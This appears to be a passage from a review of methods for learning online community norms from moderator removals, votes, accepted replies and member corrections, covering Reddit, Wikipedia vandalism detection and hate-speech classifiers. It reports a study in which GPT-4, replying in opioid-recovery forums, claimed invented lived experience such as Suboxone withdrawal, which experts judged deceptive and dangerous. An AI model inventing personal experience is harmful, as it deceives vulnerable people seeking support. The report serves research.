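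The name improved the detection of harassment most, but much of that gain had little to do with what the community tolerated. With the name, the classifier corrected 154 false alarms, but moderators had removed 106 of those comments anyway, for incivility. In one case, a user of r/classicwow, a gaming subreddit, had called someone a stupid idiot. The subreddit had no separate rule about harassment, so its moderators cited the rule about civility. The classifier had apparently learned which rule the moderators would cite. That is useful for explaining a removal but doesn't help decide whether to remove the comment.

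Earlier messages could clear up a similar confusion. One removed comment was just a product link, which might have broken a formatting rule. In the message before it, the same author had asked where to buy the product. Together the two messages looked like an advertisement, and the moderators had removed the link as spam.

### What voters reward

A removal is a moderator's yes-or-no decision, whereas votes come from many members and add up to a graded score. On Reddit, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *VASTU* (2026) reports that language models struggle to recognise what communities value. It labelled a comment "high" if its score was in the top 5% for its subreddit and "low" if it fell below the 70th percentile. Most of the "low" comments had probably offended nobody and just attracted few votes. A model trained on these labels would learn what a community admires, which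 may differ greatly from what it permits. *The Language of Approval* (2025), which studied posts in 100 subreddits, likewise found a persistent gap between the written guidelines and what earned approval.

Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, used votes to look for unwritten norms in five subreddits for people recovering from opioid addiction. From each subreddit they chose the ten posts whose replies varied most in score, and compared the highest- and lowest-scored reply to each post. Both replies had to be relevant, offer support and date from about the same time. Two graduate students with experience in clinical research independently noted why members might have preferred one reply to the other. A more senior expert reviewed their notes, and the three agreed on a list of norms.

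The popular replies tended to reassure, offer hope, draw on the writer's own experience and use the community's slang. The unpopular ones were often discouraging, very short, full of irrelevant detail, or mainly venting. For example, one person asked whether anyone regretted taking methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction, instead of simply quitting. In the top reply, someone described going from homelessness to having a flat and several pets. In the bottom reply, the writer called methadone the biggest mistake of their life. The coders thought this reply had scored badly because it reinforced stigma about the treatment and said too little. Voters may have disliked it for either reason, or just because they had had better experiences with methadone.

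Mittal and colleagues also reduced the subreddits' written rules to six norms. The votes reflected at least two of these, against prescribing treatment and against stigma, which suggests that scores carry information about what a community requires. The votes did not reflect the rule protecting anonymity, perhaps because moderators had already removed the replies that broke it. Some of the "norms" inferred from votes are closer to advice, since giving a short answer doesn't break a rule. The list of inferred norms is best read as a set of hypotheses, because it came from only 50 pairs, chosen for their extreme contrasts.

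An inferred norm can be wrong for some speakers to follow. Mittal and colleagues added norms from earlier research to their list and used it to assess replies by GPT-4, a 2023 model. About 30% of the replies appeared to share lived experience, including one in which the model claimed to have been through withdrawal from the medication Suboxone. That percentage is rough, because the automated judge sometimes counted phrases such as "I completely understand" as lived experience. The experts considered the invented experiences deceptive and potentially dangerous.

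Most of GPT-4's replies also used the community's slang, which includes words such as "addict" that can be stigmatising. Members who have been through addiction may jokingly call one another "high-functioning addicts". As with the reclaimed slur in the Berlin video, the word means something different when an outsider uses it. A norm such as "use the community's terms" does not account for who is speaking.

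### Density as a substitute for votes

Some communities have too few votes to learn from, or discuss subjects so sensitive that asking outsiders to label their posts could do harm. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning from the accepted replies alone. They assume that over time a community filters out what it dislikes, so the replies that remain cluster around what it considers appropriate. A new reply that falls in a crowded part of this cluster probably suits the community better than one outside it.

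To measure how crowded a region is, the method first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When someone posts a message, the method finds the 150 earlier messages whose embeddings are nearest to it, and collects the replies that the community accepted in those situations. It then scores a candidate reply by a kernel density estimate, which averages the candidate's closeness to each accepted reply:

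density of *x* = (1 ÷ *k*) × the sum, over the *k* accepted replies *xⱼ*, of exp(−(distance from *x* to *xⱼ*)² ÷ 2σ²)

An accepted reply identical to the candidate contributes 1, and a distant one contributes almost nothing. The bandwidth, σ, controls how quickly the contribution falls with distance, and Gerard and Volkova set it from the typical distance between the points. The formula omits a constant that would not affect comparisons between candidates.

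Suppose each reply is a point in one dimension instead of hundreds. The accepted replies are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the candidates are at 0.2 and 0.9, and the bandwidth is 0.2.

| Accepted reply | Contribution to the candidate at 0.2 | Contribution to the candidate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.0022 |
| 0.3 | 0.882 | 0.0111 |
| Average (density) | 0.922 | 0.0045 |

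The candidate reply at 0.2 scores about 200 times as high as the one at 0.9, so the method pairs them and labels the first as preferred and the second as dispreferred. It then uses many such pairs to train a language model by direct preference optimization, a standard technique that makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the other. People normally supply these preferences, but this method derives them from the density.

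The density measures how common a kind of reply is among those the community has accepted. The reply at 0.9 would score 0.0045 whether it was an insult that moderators always remove or a gay member's affectionate use of a reclaimed slur, which everyone on the forum would welcome but nobody has yet posted. The score would be the same because the three accepted replies are the same in both cases. In a real embedding, the two replies might lie in different directions, but both could be equally far from anything the community had accepted.

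The method would still mark the greeting as the worse reply even if the member posted it and everyone welcomed it. The accepted replies would then be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the density at 0.9 would rise to 0.25, but the density at 0.2 would still be 0.69. This misranking may be tolerable when a model only has to write one suitable reply, which is what Gerard and Volkova designed the method for. A moderation system that used the same score to judge members' posts would penalise people for being unusual.

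Removed posts would help distinguish the two cases. If moderators had removed posts at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the density of removals at 0.9 would be 0.92, which would suggest a prohibition. If they had removed nothing nearby, it would at least be clear that the learner had no evidence either way.

### How well density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova tested the density score on pairs of Reddit replies with known voter preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the reply voters preferred had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. Global density compares a reply with 1,000 replies drawn from the whole subreddit, while local density uses only replies to the 150 most similar messages. The last column shows results for a model trained on people's preferences.

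| Subreddit | Global density | Local density | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| r/askbaking | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| r/askculinary | 51 | 57 | 72 |
| r/askhistorians | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| r/changemyview | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49 | 65 | 72 |

Local density did better in every subreddit, by about eight percentage points on average. That makes sense if what counts as a good reply depends on the question. Gerard and Volkova describe global density as performing near chance. That description fits r/askculinary and r/asksciencefiction but hardly fits r/askhr. Local density also tended to be more accurate where voters agreed more strongly.

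The comparison set included both the preferred and the less preferred reply from each training pair, so the test showed that voters somewhat favour the kinds of reply that people commonly write in similar situations. It did not examine whether density can separate permitted replies from violations, because the task was to predict which of two replies voters liked better.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models for communities without preference labels: eating-disorder support groups on three platforms, and Russian-language groups documenting a conflict. They took replies, upvotes, likes and reposts as signs of acceptance, although people also reply to things they object to. Three language models from 2025 acted as judges, comparing the trained models' output for relevance and authenticity. They preferred the density-trained model to one that had simply learned to imitate the community's posts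 in 54% to 58% of comparisons, a modest advantage. (For the Reddit group, the paper gives 53.8% in one place and 58.8% in another.)

On a sample of 200 examples, the judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

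The method can also fail when none of the candidates resembles an accepted reply. One conversation was about whether pharmacies could safely supply their own version of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. The candidates were a muddled question about the drug's shortage and a definition of the keto diet, and the method ranked the definition higher. Gerard and Volkova call such rankings effectively arbitrary, but training treats them like any other preferences.

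### From tolerated to endorsed

Using surviving posts as evidence of a norm assumes that someone saw them and could have objected. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how often moderators miss violations. They ran surviving comments from 97 subreddits through classifiers trained on past removals, then had trained crowd workers check a sample of the flagged comments. About 6% of comments in 2016–17 and 4% in late 2020 broke one of Reddit's eight shared norms but were still up. Moderators had removed only about one violation in twenty in the first period and one in ten in the second.

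At those rates, a comment's survival is weak evidence about whether a ban exists. If moderators remove one violation in twenty, the odds formula of Cranefield and colleagues multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.95 each time a suspect comment stays up, so it would take 14 such comments to halve the odds. It is uncertain how often moderators miss violations, though, because some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments that the study counted as violations, and the record looks the same whether moderators overlooked a comment or decided to leave it.

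Even when everybody has seen a comment, the response to it reflects only the views of those who took part. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed Reddit users about opinions they might keep to themselves. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents rated their likelihood of sharing such a view at 3.9 on average and of upvoting one at 5.5. Votes may therefore capture some opinions that posts do not. Disagreeing with the community discouraged people more strongly from sharing their views where there were fewer moderators per subscriber. A forum with little moderation might therefore look more united than it is, because dissenters have stopped posting.

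Moderators also have their own interests. One of the eight shared norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found was a ban on abusing or criticising moderators, and many of the removed comments complained about how moderators had used their powers. It is doubtful that members of nearly all the subreddits wanted such complaints removed. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) acknowledges that such removals could make public criticism of moderators look rarer than it is.

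A classifier can extend a ban like this beyond what the moderators intended. When Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 test comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticism, 16 of their 60 classifiers predicted that moderators would remove all 50. The artificial wording may partly explain this, so they also checked real comments. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the dataset's comments containing "mod". However, removed comments made up half of the dataset, compared with about 5% of comments on Reddit. Adjusted for this, 90% in the dataset corresponds to a removal rate of roughly one in three on Reddit. That is far above average, but at that rate most comments mentioning a moderator stayed up.

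Gerard and Volkova warn that "behavioral acceptance should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent." People who read without posting, and people who left because they disliked the place, contribute nothing to the density, although a system trained on it may affect them. Organised groups can shift it by flooding a community with posts or votes. If members of an eating-disorder forum encourage one another to eat less, a model trained on their accepted replies will learn to encourage this too. Gerard and Volkova consider the method unsuitable for whole platforms and for small, polarised or fast-changing communities. For sensitive groups such as mental health forums, they want developers to consult the people affected before using it.

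## Learning from labelled actions and members' corrections

A system that learns from removals and votes has to guess what people objected to, and whether they objected at all. A community can reduce the guesswork by labelling some past actions as violations or ordinary behaviour, and by correcting the system when it misjudges new ones. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues have built several systems that learn this way and tested them on Wikipedia's ban on vandalism.

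### A check before publication

Their 2021 framework checks each edit before the rest of the community sees it. Software converts the edit into a list of features, such as the number of swear words and the change in the article's length, and a classifier uses these to decide whether the edit is vandalism. If the classifier decides it is, the system blocks the edit and tells the author why, and the author can object. Otherwise the edit goes live, and members can still report it.

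Under this design, any reader may spot vandalism that slipped through, but at first only the author knows that the system has blocked a harmless edit. A newcomer whose first edit is blocked may leave without reporting the mistake, so the system would probably receive corrections for only some of its false alarms.

The 2021 classifier was a logistic model tree. It sorts edits into branches by testing their features, then uses a formula at the end of each branch to weigh the features and estimate the probability of vandalism. At least three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each edit in the training data. The workers did not have to be Wikipedia editors, so the tree may have learned what outsiders mean by vandalism. It caught 63.8% of the vandalism (its recall), and 78.1% of the edits it flagged were vandalism (its precision).

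### Making rare violations count

The data contained 32,439 edits, of which 2,394, or about 7%, were vandalism. A classifier that labelled every edit regular would be right 93% of the time but would detect no vandalism. Ordinary training pushes a classifier toward this because far more of its possible errors are on regular edits. Machine learning researchers call this problem class imbalance.

The simplest remedy is to discard regular edits until the two classes are the same size, but here that would waste more than 27,000 examples. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2022), in *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection*, instead trained an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote. The class sizes determine how many classifiers the ensemble needs:

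number of classifiers = regular edits ÷ vandalism edits = 30,045 ÷ 2,394 ≈ 12.5

Each of the 12 classifiers trains on all 2,394 vandalism edits and on 2,394 regular edits that no other classifier uses. Every classifier therefore has balanced data, and the ensemble uses nearly all the regular edits. The ensemble labels each edit by majority vote. Voting helps when the classifiers make different mistakes, but they all train on the same vandalism examples, so an error in those labels affects every vote.

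The classifiers were very small neural networks. Freitas dos Santos, who named the system Feedback-Driven Adaptive Learning (FeDAL) in a 2024 thesis, gave each network 57 inputs, one per feature, followed by layers of six and three units. Each network therefore had fewer than 400 adjustable weights.

### Concept drift, formally

FeDAL also has to keep up when members change their minds. Let *X* stand for the features of an edit and *y* for the verdict on it, 1 for a violation and 0 for regular behaviour. Concept drift has occurred between an earlier time *u* and the present time *t* if

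P*ₜ*(*X*, *y*) ≠ P*ᵤ*(*X*, *y*)

Combinations of features and verdict can become more or less common for several reasons. If a news story attracts many vandals, the share of violations, P(*y*), goes up. If vandals switch from swear words to false dates, violations look different, which changes P(*X* | *y*). If members come to accept a term they used to prohibit, the same features lead to a different verdict, which changes P(*y* | *X*). These changes can occur together, but only the last is a change in the norm's meaning. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues call it real concept drift and built their system to follow it.

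The definition depends on which features *X* includes. If an affectionate use of a slur and an attack with the same slur produce identical features, the classifier must treat them the same way. If members later accepted the affectionate use but still condemned the attack, retraining on those features would not enable the classifier to distinguish them.

To detect drift, the 2022 algorithms compare the current ratio of vandalism to regular edits with an earlier one. In the paper's example, the ratio falls from 0.07 to 0.03. The test would miss a change that left the ratio the same, as when a community starts to accept one kind of edit and forbid another that is equally common. It would also miss a community becoming stricter, because it detects only falls in the ratio. But the networks would still train on the new labels, because the test only controls adjustments such as adding classifiers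 or giving vandalism more weight.

### Training in blocks

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues update the existing networks as edits arrive, because retraining from scratch after every correction would be slow and require the community to store all its past data. In mini-batch training, the algorithm waits until it has a block of 512 edits. At the original rate of vandalism, a typical block would contain about 38 vandalism edits and 474 regular ones.

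The algorithm puts the features on a common scale, using only the data in the block, and calculates how many classifiers it needs. If the number exceeds a set maximum, it copies the vandalism edits until the number is within the limit. It then adds the corrected edits, builds a balanced training set for each network, and trains the networks. Afterwards it discards the block, so the networks retain information from older blocks only in their weights.

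Corrections are usually scarce, so the algorithm copies them too. The number of copies is the number of vandalism edits divided by the number of corrected edits. If members correct two edits in a block with 38 vandalism edits, the algorithm makes 19 copies of each. In the 2022 version, every network trains on all these copies, whereas only one network trains on each ordinary regular edit.

Under this formula, a single correction can count as much as all the vandalism in its block. This lets the system respond quickly when only a few members object, but a mistaken or malicious correction would have the same influence.

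### Training on one edit at a time

Online training updates the networks after every edit, so the community does not have to store a block. The algorithm can't calculate the average of a feature from a single edit, so it keeps a running one:

new average = old average + (new value − old average) ÷ number of edits so far

If the first 99 edits contained two swear words on average and the hundredth contains 12, the average rises to 2.1. A similar formula tracks how widely the values vary.

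The algorithm can't build balanced sets from single edits, so it varies how many times each network trains on an edit. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues set the target share of each class at 50% of the data, and the average number of repetitions is that target divided by the class's actual share. This gives about 6.8 repetitions for vandalism and 0.54 for regular edits. For each edit, each network draws its own number of repetitions from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for random counts, with that average. A network would therefore skip about 58% of regular edits, and different networks would skip different ones. If a member has corrected an edit, the algorithm duplicates it and trains all the networks on it again.

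In the thesis, Freitas dos Santos replaced the random draws with a fixed scheme. Every network trains on every vandalism edit. An edit that members have relabelled as regular goes to half the networks plus one, or seven out of 12, which is just enough for a majority in a vote. Every other regular edit goes to a single network, in rotation.

### A simulated change of mind

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues had no corrections from real members, so they simulated them. They split the data into halves and trained the networks on the first half with its original labels. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 1,197 vandalism edits in the second half by similarity into four groups of 618, 442, 117 and 20. They relabelled every edit in the largest group as regular, as if the community had decided to accept edits of that kind. This left 579 vandalism edits and cut their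 share of the second half from 7.4% to 3.6%.

The thesis repeated the experiment with the new online algorithm and a slightly different split, in which the relabelled group had 555 edits. It also added batch training, which trains from scratch on all the old and new data and gives new edits 100 times the weight of old ones. The table shows average recall, the percentage of each kind of edit that the system classified correctly. For relabelled edits, the correct verdict is now "regular".

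| Edits | Mini-batch, 2022 | Online, 2022 | Mini-batch, thesis | Online, thesis | Batch, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism, without drift | 90.8 | 86.2 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 89.1 |
| Regular, without drift | 89.7 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Vandalism, with drift | 86.5 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Regular, with drift | 87.1 | 90.3 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| Relabelled | 87.1 | 92.8 | 85.4 | 92.1 | 86.9 |

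In a 2022 study, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues found that online training did better than mini-batch training on the relabelled edits but much worse on the remaining vandalism. They attribute both results to a bias towards classifying edits as "regular". A system that called every edit regular would score 100% on the relabelled edits without learning anything about the community's change of mind.

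To allow for this bias, one can compare how often each system accepted the relabelled edits with how often it accepted edits that were still vandalism. Online training accepted 92.8% of the relabelled edits and 22.1% of the vandalism, a gap of 70.7 percentage points. Mini-batch training accepted 87.1% and 13.5%, a gap of 73.6 points, so by this measure it was slightly better at separating what the community now accepted from what it still prohibited. The comparison is rough, partly because the 2022 paper may contain a copying error. It gives the same average and standard deviation for mini-batch training on relabelled edits as on all regular edits. However, the thesis found the same trade-off.

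The new online algorithm narrowed the difference in vandalism recall under drift from 8.6 points to 4.7. Without drift, it caught slightly more vandalism than mini-batch training, reversing the 2022 result. In 2022, online training took about ten seconds to process 512 edits and mini-batch training about four, but by the end of the thesis experiments online training was faster. Batch training was the most stable once drift had begun, but it took longer with every new block because it reprocessed all the earlier edits.

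The averages also don't show how poorly the networks did just after the change. Recall on the relabelled edits was almost zero at first, because the networks had learned to treat such edits as vandalism. In the 2022 experiment, online training needed about 12,000 edits to match the overall recall of mini-batch training. A community that makes 100 edits a day would take four months to produce that many.

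Freitas dos Santos compared the ensemble with a single network to test whether it was worth the extra resources. Without drift, a single network trained in blocks caught about as much vandalism as the ensemble. With drift, it readily accepted the relabelled edits, but learning to do so made it miss more of the remaining vandalism. When trained online, the single network caught less vandalism than the ensemble, both with and without drift.

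The thesis also compared copying rare edits with SMOTE, a popular alternative that invents examples lying between existing ones. Once drift had begun, SMOTE improved recall on regular and relabelled edits but caught less vandalism. Some of its invented examples were unlike any real edit. For instance, one feature records whether the author is anonymous or registered, and an invented example can fall halfway between the two, which no real author can.

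### The edits that changed label

The relabelled group was an odd choice to represent a community's change of mind. Two of the 57 features record whether the next comment on the article mentions vandalism and whether someone reverted the edit, that is, restored the earlier text. Freitas dos Santos reports that 97.5% of the relabelled edits in the thesis had the first feature and 96.7% had the second. The 2022 group was drawn from the same data by the same method, so it was probably similar.

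The simulation therefore treated as acceptable the edits that Wikipedia's editors had most visibly rejected. A real community might start to tolerate a kind of joke or a style of writing, but it would hardly accept an edit because someone had just undone it and complained of vandalism. The change was also easy to learn, because a network could learn most of it by reversing the importance of two features. The thesis found that both features did lose importance as evidence of vandalism.

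The same features make the results hard to apply to the 2021 design, which has to decide whether to publish an edit before anyone can comment on it. A comment that follows an edit is a sanctioning signal, so a system that relies on it is partly using the community's verdict on that edit. A fair test of blocking edits before publication would have to leave out such features, and recall would probably fall.

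### What recall hides

Even if the recall figures held up in practice, members would notice something they don't show, namely how many blocked edits were harmless. The 2022 paper does not report precision, but it follows from the recalls and the number of edits in each class. Without drift, mini-batch training caught 90.75% of 2,394 vandalism edits, or about 2,173, and wrongly flagged 10.29% of 30,045 regular edits, or about 3,092:

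precision = 2,173 ÷ (2,173 + 3,092) ≈ 41%

So about three in five flagged edits were harmless. This is a calculation from the paper's figures and assumes vandalism is as common in use as in the data. The table applies the same calculation to 1,000 edits (74 vandalism, 926 regular) and includes the 2021 classifier for comparison.

| System | Vandalism caught | Regular edits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
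| Logistic model tree, 2021 | 47 | 13 | 78% |
| Mini-batch ensemble, 2022 | 67 | 95 | 41% |
| Online ensemble, 2022 | 64 | 65 | 49% |

Compared with the 2021 tree, the mini-batch ensemble catches 20 more vandalism edits and blocks 82 more harmless ones. This is an improvement only if the community considers missing those 20 violations worse than wrongly blocking those 82 contributions. Precision falls further as violations become rarer. The thesis's test of the systems under drift used 117 vandalism edits and 3,127 regular ones, and the recalls imply that only 17% to 20% of flagged edits were vandalism.

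Balancing the data explains much of this, because each network trains as though half of all edits were vandalism. The real data contain 12.5 regular edits for every vandalism edit. So if a network's estimates would be accurate for classes of equal size, an edit it rates as 50% likely to be vandalism has a true chance of only about 7%. The estimate would have to be about 93% for the true chance to reach 50%. A community could therefore keep the same networks and raise the threshold for blocking, which would catch less vandalism but block fewer harmless edits.

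Freitas dos Santos argues that in online communities, blocking offensive actions may matter more than avoiding false alarms about regular behaviour. Freitas dos Santos uses this argument in the thesis to defend AUC-ROC, which measures how well a system ranks vandalism above regular edits but changes little when false alarms are numerous. All three training methods scored at least 0.95 on it when there was no drift. The argument for tolerating false alarms is stronger for slurs aimed at members than for most vandalism, which other editors can quickly undo.

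Wikipedia's own practice tends to be more cautious. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, built a tool called Automoderator that undoes published edits that are probably vandalism. According to Chris Albon, who describes it as a tool "we made at the Foundation", each community chooses how likely an edit must be to be vandalism before the tool undoes it, and Turkish Wikipedia's threshold is around 0.985. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Define Automoderator's default configuration for small wikis* proposes the same figure and labels it "cautious".

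The tool's false positive rate is about 1%, according to an estimate in a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the developers plan their work. The estimate is based on the share of the tool's reverts that someone other than the original editor later undoes. That is one minus precision, so it can be compared with the 59% for the mini-batch ensemble, although the models and data differ. The true error rate may be higher, because people may not notice when the tool undoes a harmless edit. Such a high threshold must also let through a lot of vandalism.

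### Corrections from real members

The simulation shows that the networks can learn a new label for edits while retaining most of what they had learned about vandalism. The conditions were favourable, since the change happened all at once, it covered every edit in a group of similar ones, and nobody disagreed. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues say that their interpretation rests on this consistency, and the thesis leaves to future work a test in which only some of the similar edits change label.

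The experiments also simulated many corrections. The relabelled edits slightly outnumbered the remaining vandalism, so little copying was needed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about blocks with only one or two corrections, where copying has the greatest effect.

Real members would probably be more consistent about some norms than others. *Norm Violations in Online Discourse* (2025), which draws on a collaboration with an online platform, distinguishes civil norms, about how people treat one another, from epistemic norms, about how they handle facts and arguments. People judged civil violations fairly consistently but disagreed widely about epistemic ones. Vandalism can involve either, since an editor may insert an insult or a false date. A ban on hate speech is mainly a civil norm, but Chance and colleagues found low agreement about reclaimed slurs, which suggests that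 members would disagree about some hate speech cases too.

The copying rule could reverse how the networks classify a type of edit even when members have corrected only some examples of it. Suppose a block contains 38 vandalism edits, ten of them nearly identical jokes, and members correct three of the ten. The other seven keep the label "vandalism", perhaps because members agree with it or because nobody looked. The block now has 35 vandalism edits and three corrected ones, so the algorithm makes about 12 copies of each correction. Every network then trains on about 35 examples in which the joke is acceptable and seven in which it is vandalism, and will probably start to classify the joke as acceptable.

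## Learning classes of hate speech from text, across communities

The vandalism classifiers used 57 features of an edit rather than its words. Those features don't show whom the edit attacks, so an insult aimed at women and one aimed at Muslims can have the same feature values. To recognise particular kinds of hate speech, Freitas dos Santos therefore switched to models that take the text itself as input.

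A developer pre-trains a language model on a huge amount of general text, and a community then fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples. The model represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. This could help with reclaimed slurs, because the same word would get different numbers in a greeting than in a threat. But the model will only learn to treat the two uses differently if somebody labels examples of both.

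### A model with a fixed list of classes

The first text system in the thesis, Language Model Adaptive Learning (LaMAL), fine-tunes a language model on one block of edits at a time, much as the mini-batch ensemble did, but it uses a single model. If violations make up too small a share of a block, LaMAL drops some of the regular edits.

Freitas dos Santos tried two models from 2019, DistilBERT, with about 66 million adjustable weights, and RoBERTa, with about 125 million. Both are tiny by today's standards. The test data contained 639 edits with hate speech and 30,045 regular ones. DistilBERT caught 93.3% of the hate speech and wrongly flagged 0.66% of the regular edits, while RoBERTa caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged 0.56%. DistilBERT's precision follows from these figures:

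precision = (0.933 × 639) ÷ (0.933 × 639 + 0.0066 × 30,045) ≈ 596 ÷ 794 ≈ 75%

About one in four of the edits LaMAL flagged was harmless, compared with three in five for the mini-batch ensemble. But LaMAL had an easier test, which left out the 1,755 vandalism edits that did not count as hate speech. The models therefore never had to tell hate speech from other vandalism. Freitas dos Santos also corrected misspelled insults by hand, although people often misspell them on purpose to get past a filter.

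LaMAL can also sort violations into classes. Freitas dos Santos read the 639 edits and identified six classes: swearing, insults and ableism (attacks on people in general or on disabled people), sexual harassment, racism, attacks on LGBTQIA+ people, and misogyny. One edit can belong to several. This notion of hate speech is broad, since an edit could qualify just by containing foul language. At most 197 of the 639 edits fell into the last three classes.

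Both models caught nearly nine in ten of the anti-LGBTQIA+ attacks but did worse on the rarest classes. DistilBERT caught 75% of the racist edits and 58% of the misogynistic ones, while RoBERTa caught 63% and 72%. The data had only 32 racist and 56 misogynistic edits, so these figures varied a lot from one run to the next.

LaMAL has one output for each class on a fixed list, so if members began to object to a kind of attack that wasn't on the list, it would have no output for it. It also learns only from the community's own examples, and a new community may have very few.

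### One adapter for each class

*Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* (Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system meant to solve both problems. CAL can add classes as members identify them and can begin with examples from other communities.

CAL leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and inserts adapters between its layers. An adapter is a small neural network, usually with about 3% as many weights as the full model. It takes the numbers that represent a word at one layer, makes a correction to them, and passes them on. In the standard design, the calculation is

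output = *h* + *W*₂ × ReLU(*W*₁ × *h*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers for one word, which has 768 entries in DistilBERT. The weights *W*₁ compress it to a shorter list, ReLU replaces any negative numbers with zero, and the weights *W*₂ expand the result back to 768 entries. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues compressed the list by a factor of 16, to 48 entries. The shorter list limits how complicated a correction the adapter can learn, which reduces the risk that it will memorise a handful of examples.

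CAL trains a separate adapter for each class of violation. Each edit goes through the same DistilBERT model six times, once with each adapter, which produces six yes-or-no labels. Updating the misogyny adapter cannot damage the racism adapter, because they share only weights that never change. Training also takes few enough resources that the researchers could run their experiments on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

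To update the misogyny adapter, for example, CAL assembles a block of 256 sentences. Half are misogynistic, and CAL draws the other half at random from the remaining violations. If there are too few examples to fill the block, CAL makes more by replacing words in existing sentences with synonyms or deleting words at random.

Altering a sentence can stop it from being a violation, as when "not" is deleted from "these people do not belong here". CAL therefore sends altered sentences back to members to be labelled again. For a new class, it alters sentences that members have already labelled as violations, but for an existing class, it alters only sentences that the current adapter detects. This could reinforce the adapter's blind spots, because CAL will not generate variants of the kinds of violation that the adapter misses.

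The relabelling could also be a lot of work. Only 32 Wikipedia edits were labelled racist, so a training set with four-fifths of the data would contain about 26. Someone would have to read the roughly 100 altered sentences needed to fill the racist half of one block.

CAL then loads the adapter for the class, or creates one if the class is new, and trains it on the block. New classes have to come from members, who notice that a kind of attack is missing from the list, name it and label some examples. The thesis leaves how members would agree on a new class to future work. The experiment used the same six classes throughout, so it did not test adding a seventh.

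### What borrowed examples added

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues took examples from three public datasets. A software engineering community on the chat platform Slack supplied 349 examples of swearing. ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages that people sent to chatbots, supplied 273 insults and 456 examples of sexual harassment. A third dataset, for which people and machine learning models generated hate speech, supplied 512 examples each of racism, anti-LGBTQIA+ attacks and misogyny. The researchers treat each dataset as a community, although only the Slack data came from a community in the ordinary sense.

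They compared three ways of training the adapters: on the borrowed examples only, on Wikipedia edits only, and on the borrowed examples followed by Wikipedia edits. They tested all three on Wikipedia edits. In each run they trained on four-fifths of the 639 edits and tested on the rest, and they averaged the results of ten runs.

They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

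Suppose 56 edits are misogynistic, and an adapter flags 50 edits as misogynistic, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 80% (40 of 50), its recall is 71% (40 of 56) and its F1 is 0.75.

| Class | Wikipedia edits | Borrowed only | Wikipedia only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 126 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Insults and ableism | 212 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Sexual harassment | 233 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
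| Racism | 32 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Anti-LGBTQIA+ attacks | 109 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Misogyny | 56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Using both kinds of data gave the best average in every class. Misogyny gained most, rising from 0.49 with Wikipedia edits alone to 0.79.

Each score appears to be the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising the class and one for recognising everything else. This fits the paper's precision and recall figures, whereas the usual formula does not. If so, an adapter that never flagged any edit as misogynistic would score 0 for misogyny and about 0.95 for the rest, averaging 0.48. The adapter trained on Wikipedia alone scored 0.49, so it had learned almost nothing about misogyny from the roughly 45 examples in its training data.

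By the same backward calculation, the adapter trained on both kinds of data caught only about half of the misogynistic edits, and about three-quarters of the edits it flagged were misogynistic. LaMAL's recall for misogyny was already 58% with DistilBERT, without any outside data. The comparison is uncertain because the thesis doesn't give LaMAL's precision for this class, and its recall may have been calculated differently. Still, the borrowed examples may mostly have made up for how little an adapter can learn from 45 sentences. A comparison with a fully fine-tuned model would have helped settle this.

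The borrowed examples improved F1 in all ten runs for insults, anti-LGBTQIA+ attacks and misogyny. This follows from the p-value of 0.002, the lowest that the researchers' test can give for ten pairs of results. The gain for swearing was small but also significant (p = 0.027). But the ten runs reused the same 639 edits, so they were not independent, and the p-values probably make the gains look more certain than they are.

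F1 did not improve significantly for sexual harassment (p = 0.083) or racism (p = 0.084). The adapter for sexual harassment already scored 0.90 without borrowed examples, because Wikipedia supplied plenty of its own. For racism, the paper's text mentions only the lack of a gain in precision, and the F1 result appears in its table of p-values. The borrowed examples raised average recall for racism from 77% to 98%, while precision fell from 87% to 83%. With about six racist edits in each test, even a real improvement would have been hard to confirm.

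### Why the borrowed adapters misfired

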